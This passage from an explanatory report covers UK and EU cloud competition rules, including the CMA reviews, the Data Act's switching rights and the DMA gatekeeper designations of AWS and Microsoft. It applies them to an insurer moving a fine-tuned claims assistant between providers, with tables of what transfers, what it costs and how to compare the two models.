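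These promises to the CMA are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press says, but both companies also agreed to put the rules on data fees into UK customers' contracts, which customers can enforce.

The CMA reviewed progress in October. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA now wants both companies to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. In November, the CMA sent developers a questionnaire about managing this access and switching providers, with answers due by December 3, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027.

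Microsoft welcomed what it described as a finding that its cloud position doesn't justify strategic market status, but the CMA has not concluded this. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA is keeping a full investigation under review.

The CMA has made more formal progress on licensing. It has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal.

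### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 12, 2025. Its switching rules cover providers of every size.

A provider's contract can require at most two months' notice. The provider then has up to 30 days to help the customer move, and must keep the service running during that time. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider has to explain why within 14 working days and can take up to seven months. After the move, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. If the insurer gave two months' notice on January 12, 2027, the notice would end on March 12, the move on April 11 and the retrieval period no earlier than May 11.

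From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge customers for switching. Until then, they can charge no more than the switch costs them. The ban covers egress fees but not normal service fees or penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Providers can still charge for transfers at cost when a customer uses two clouds side by side.

The customer can take its "exportable data", which covers its inputs to the service, the outputs it received, and other data that its use of the service directly or indirectly generated or helped to generate. The definition excludes anything protected by the intellectual property rights or trade secrets of the provider or a third party. The customer can also take digital assets, such as applications, that it has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider.

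In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter switching rules for some custom-made services and smaller providers, so the insurer's lawyers should check the current text.

### Is a tuned model exportable data?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this, so the answers below are interpretation.

| What the insurer wants to take | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims and adjusters' letters | Yes | The insurer supplied them |
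| Logged requests and answers | Yes | They are the service's input and output |
| Grader code and rubrics | Yes | The insurer wrote them and can use them anywhere |
| The model that applies a rubric | No | It belongs to the provider or another developer |
| An adapter or full weights trained from an open-weight model | Arguably yes | The insurer's use helped generate them, and the licence usually lets others run the base model |
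| An adapter for a closed model | Doubtful | It may reveal trade secrets |
| Full weights of a tuned closed model | Almost certainly not | They contain the developer's own work |

The insurer's best argument for taking an adapter is that it falls under the Act's broad wording, which includes data indirectly generated by a customer's use of the service. The adapter would not exist without the insurer's claims and grader. A provider may withhold data about the service's internal workings to protect trade secrets, but under the Act this must not impede or delay switching.

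The provider could reply that "output" means the model's answers, not the weights that produce them. It could add that the insurer's right to use the adapter comes entirely from its contract with the provider. For a closed model, even the adapter's dimensions would reveal the size of the model's layers, which the developer may keep secret. Under another part of the Act, providers don't have to hand over digital assets that are trade secrets or protected by intellectual property rights.

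For closed models, winning this argument would help the insurer little, since an adapter is useless without its base model. It would matter much more for open-weight models tuned on services that don't offer a download, such as Bedrock. Anyone can download Qwen3 32B, so Amazon would find it harder to argue that the adapter is useless elsewhere or reveals the model's design. Amazon might still claim that the adapter reveals something about its training methods. Amazon has published a register of the data customers can export from its services, so the insurer can check the Bedrock entry before choosing a base model.

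The Act also exempts test versions that a provider offers for a limited time. Google released reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini as a preview, and Microsoft's Programmed Training is also a preview, so either company could argue that its service is exempt for now. A model built specially for one customer, as OpenAI did for Harvey, could fall under a separate exemption that lets the provider keep charging for switching providers.

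Even where the Act clearly applies, the insurer may end up with a worse assistant after changing provider. Only providers of raw computing have to help customers get comparable results from the new service. Providers of higher-level services, which probably include managed tuning, have to offer open interfaces and export data in a usable format.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. Neither Amazon's cloud nor Microsoft's met the Act's size thresholds, but the European Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper on other grounds. In November 2025 it opened an investigation into each company, and a third into whether the Act's rules suit cloud services.

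The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (June 2026) pointed to lock-in and high switching costs. The Commission also said the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Eleven months earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role, though it expected AI to become more important. Customers' priorities may have changed that quickly, but the Commission's statement gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from changes in the market and how much from the authorities' judgement.

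On December 8, 2026, the Commission designated AWS and Microsoft as gatekeepers for cloud services. They have six months to comply. Inside IT's *EU will AWS und Azure strenger regulieren* (2026) reports that AWS will challenge the decision in court. Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini.

The third investigation is still open, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. In a speech, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, also signalled more investigations into AI and cloud services (The News International, *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA*, 2026).

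Gatekeepers can't favour their own products and must make it easier for customers to take their data elsewhere. As with the Data Act, it is unclear whether a tuned model's weights count as the customer's data. Microsoft's complaint about Google also seems partly justified here, because an insurer with a tuned Gemini can rely on the Data Act but gets no help from the new designations.

### Moving a tuned model from Foundry to Bedrock

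Suppose the insurer has used reinforcement fine-tuning to train o4-mini on Foundry and wants to move its claims assistant to Amazon. It can't take the tuned model, so it plans to train Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock to do the same work.

| Part of the assistant | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Training claims and adjusters' decisions | Transfer, after conversion to Bedrock's format |
| Python grader | Transfers to Lambda, with some changes |
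| Microsoft's built-in graders and scoring formula | The insurer rewrites them as code |
| Rubric for the letters | Transfers, but a different model may have to apply it |
| Standing instructions | Transfer, but may need rewriting for Nova |
| Test questions and saved answers | Transfer |
| Content filters and access permissions | The insurer sets them up again |
| Tuned weights | Stay with Microsoft |

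Even with the same rubric, a new judging model may score the same letters differently. If the gap between the scores of good and poor letters shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, and the letter counts for half the total score, the extra reward for writing a good letter falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The insurer can catch this before training by having the old and new judging models score the same hundred letters.

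It then has to train the model, probably more than once, since settings that worked for o4-mini may not suit Nova.

The insurer also has to record a new baseline and repeat every test, because its old results describe a different model.

Comparing the two assistants' decisions takes more claims than one might expect. Suppose the insurer tries both on 500 held-back claims. Only the old model gets 35 of them right, and only the new model gets another 25 right. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong. The new model's accuracy is therefore 2 percentage points lower. The uncertainty in that difference is roughly:

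standard error ≈ √(share of claims that only one model gets right / number of claims) = √(0.12 / 500) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The new model could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points worse to 1 point better. The insurer would need about 1,150 claims for a 2-point drop to be reasonably clear evidence that it was worse.

### What the move costs

The figures below are illustrative, but the gap between the first row and the others is so large that the exact numbers hardly matter.

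| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | 40 GB of old claims at $0.09 per GB | $4 |
| Converting the data and grader | 5 days of an engineer's time at $800 | $4,000 |
| Training | 3 runs at $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Checking answers | 1,200 answers at 5 minutes each, by adjusters paid $60 an hour | $6,000 |
| Security and legal review | 10 days at $800 | $8,000 |
| Keeping the old model running | 1 extra month at $2 an hour | $1,440 |

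Everything except the data transfer adds up to $23,940. Even if those estimates were all ten times too high, that work would still cost more than 600 times as much as moving the data. At $0.09 per GB, the insurer would have to move about 266 terabytes for the transfer fee to equal the other costs.

Some companies do have that much data. An insurer moving its whole business might have decades of scanned documents, photographs and phone recordings, and would benefit from the end of egress fees. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) call the removal of these fees "benignly unproductive" for competition. They want lawmakers to tackle the way large cloud companies bundle products. For a tuned model, they are right that the fees barely matter.

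The CMA's work on logins and access could save the insurer more, because setting up permissions takes engineers' time. The Data Act's timetable may also help the insurer more than its ban on charges, because two months' notice and a 30-day transition allow it to run the assistants side by side for about three months. It should still train and test the new model before giving notice, because a failed training run could easily use up several weeks of that time.

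The move would be much simpler if the insurer had tuned an open-weight model on SageMaker and kept the weights. In the example above, it would save the $8,500 for conversion and training. The insurer would still need a security review. It would also need some testing, because the new provider might run the model at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change some answers. But checking that the same model still behaves the same way is far easier than deciding whether a different model is good enough to replace it.
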